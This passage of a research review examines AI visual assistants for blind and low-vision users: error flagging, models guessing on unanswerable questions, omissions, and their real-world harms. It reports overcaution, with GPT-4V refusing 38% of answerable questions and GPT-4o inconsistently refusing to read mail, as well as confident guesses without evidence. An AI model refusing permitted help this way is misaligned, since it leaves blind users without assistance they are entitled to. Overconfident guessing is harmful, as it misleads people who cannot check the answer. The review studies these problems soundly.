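People who read the summary flagged about five times as many claims as people who read a single description. Excluding flags that were irrelevant or concerned opinions, 88% of their flags were right, compared with 78% for a single description, so they weren't just becoming suspicious of everything.

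The fivefold increase probably overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more false claims to find than one does. The counts also cover only the claims people flagged, so they don't show what share of the false claims people missed. And the researchers asked everyone to look for unreliable claims, which people don't usually do when they want to know what is in a bottle.

People who had only one description had little evidence for judging its accuracy. A lack of detail prompted 13 of their 24 flags, and hedged language prompted five. Both are poor guides to accuracy. One participant found a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

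When people had several descriptions, nearly all their flags came from inconsistencies between them. Comparing descriptions works better but can still mislead people. One person doubted a correct statement about Romania on the map because only some of the models had mentioned it. People can also trust a false statement because several models agree on it. Automatic checks that compare a model's repeated answers have the same weakness.

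Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best. Most found the full list of descriptions too much to remember, because a screen reader reads them aloud one after another. Participants most wanted to use the tool when a mistake would be serious, as with medicines or the path of a tornado. Touch can help settle a disagreement between models. For example, one participant pointed out that if one model describes a bottle as square and another as round, a person holding it can tell which is right.

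### Answers about things the camera didn't show

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) reports a survey of 106 visually impaired people and tests of 12 open models on tasks suggested by the survey answers. Of the people surveyed, 87% already used AI for visual help or would do so. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and people often added that they had trouble verifying what they were told. In April 2026, the Danish site Sciencenews published an article based on this research, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), about models that guess when they should say they can't tell.

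Seven models answered questions about videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed. When the video didn't show what was needed to answer a question, the models admitted this only 7.7 to 17.7% of the time. For example, when asked what was written on a parcel, one model answered "Amazon" although the video didn't contain enough information to tell. LLaVA-Video was the best of the seven at describing objects that were there (78.2%) and the worst at recognising questions it couldn't answer. Prompting the models to express uncertainty produced only modest gains or made them express it about answerable questions too.

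Hildebrandt's report opens with an illustrative example, which doesn't come from the research, of a woman who picks the wrong medicine box on an AI's advice. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested the models' answers but didn't study what people did with them.

Other evidence suggests that blind people would find it hard to reject such guesses. For *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), Huh, Xu and colleagues collected answers from six VLMs and professional describers to 600 questions blind people had asked about their own photos. Blind raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did.

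### Omissions, refusals and hedges

A model that guesses less will refuse or hedge more, which is also a drawback. In Huh and colleagues' collection, 230 of the 600 questions were unanswerable, often because the photo was blurred or showed the wrong thing. In 59% of its responses to these questions, GPT-4V wrote that it couldn't answer, about as often as the professional describers (56%). But GPT-4V also did this for 38% of the answerable questions, compared with 6% for the describers.

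That is about 136 such statements for unanswerable questions and 141 for answerable ones. Only about half of GPT-4V's statements that it couldn't tell were therefore about photos that lacked the answer, compared with about 85% of the describers' statements. Some of these responses also included a tentative answer, so they weren't all useless, but a warning that is wrong half the time gives a blind person little reason to take a new photo or find help.

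When GPT-4o refused to read text in the diary study, it was usually because it treated the content as sensitive, but it did this inconsistently. It refused to read the details on one person's envelope but read out another's letter in full, including salary details. When text was unreadable, it tended to guess instead of refusing. The refusals therefore did little to protect people from errors, and they could force someone to show private mail to a sighted person. For things like eye colour, one participant wanted a best guess with a caveat instead of a refusal.

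People's questions give some idea of what descriptions leave out. Participants in the diary study asked at least one question in 68% of entries, often to hear a label word for word or to learn small details, such as whether a sausage was cooked. One woman compared getting all the information to "pulling teeth". Not everyone wanted long descriptions, though, and some disliked remarks about mood, such as calling a room "warm".

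Descriptions can also omit things that a user would never think to ask about. Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study reported that Seeing AI read the words on a form but left out the checkboxes and the blanks to fill in. Karamolegkou and colleagues inspected captions from two leading models and found that about a third of those from each model were accurate but missed culturally important details. One caption described a South Korean 500-won coin as an elegant coin with a bird on it.

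In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) studied omissions rather than false statements in descriptions of 3D computer models. Ten blind or low-vision people listened to the descriptions, asked questions, shaped the objects in clay and then requested one change to each design. Researchers playing an AI assistant answered from prepared scripts. The descriptions gave a general impression of an object but not enough detail to specify a change, partly because the participants didn't know which features to ask about. Only two of the ten had done any 3D modelling, so inexperience may explain some of the difficulty. Still, being able to ask questions doesn't fully make up for an incomplete description.

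### Evidence on decisions and harm

These studies measure trust much better than harm. The diary study recorded few consequences of wrong answers. One person got the wrong seat number on a plane, which caused confusion during boarding. Another asked whether a cheese had blue mould and was told it had none, but a friend nearby saw the mould. In the interviews, the person with the wrong phone extension found out by calling it. The app in the diary study also misread doses of medicine, but the study's published results don't describe anyone taking a wrong dose.

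This is weak evidence that the errors are harmless. For safety, the researchers had to tell participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which reduced the chance of serious harm. All the participants were also experienced users of such apps. The known consequences come only from errors that somebody noticed. Someone who followed a wrong cooking time and whose meal turned out badly might have blamed the recipe rather than the app.

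Nor does a high rate of false answers prove that people would be better off without the app, since the alternative may be no answer at all. Take the answers about text in the diary study, of which 64 contained nothing false and 54 did. Suppose that someone acts on such answers without checking, gaining $G$ from each good one and losing $L$ from each bad one. They come out ahead if

$$64G>54L$$

so $L$ must be less than about 1.2 times $G$. Choosing between two tins of soup probably meets that condition, because opening the wrong one costs little. Reading the dose on a medicine bottle doesn't, unless the person has another way to check it.
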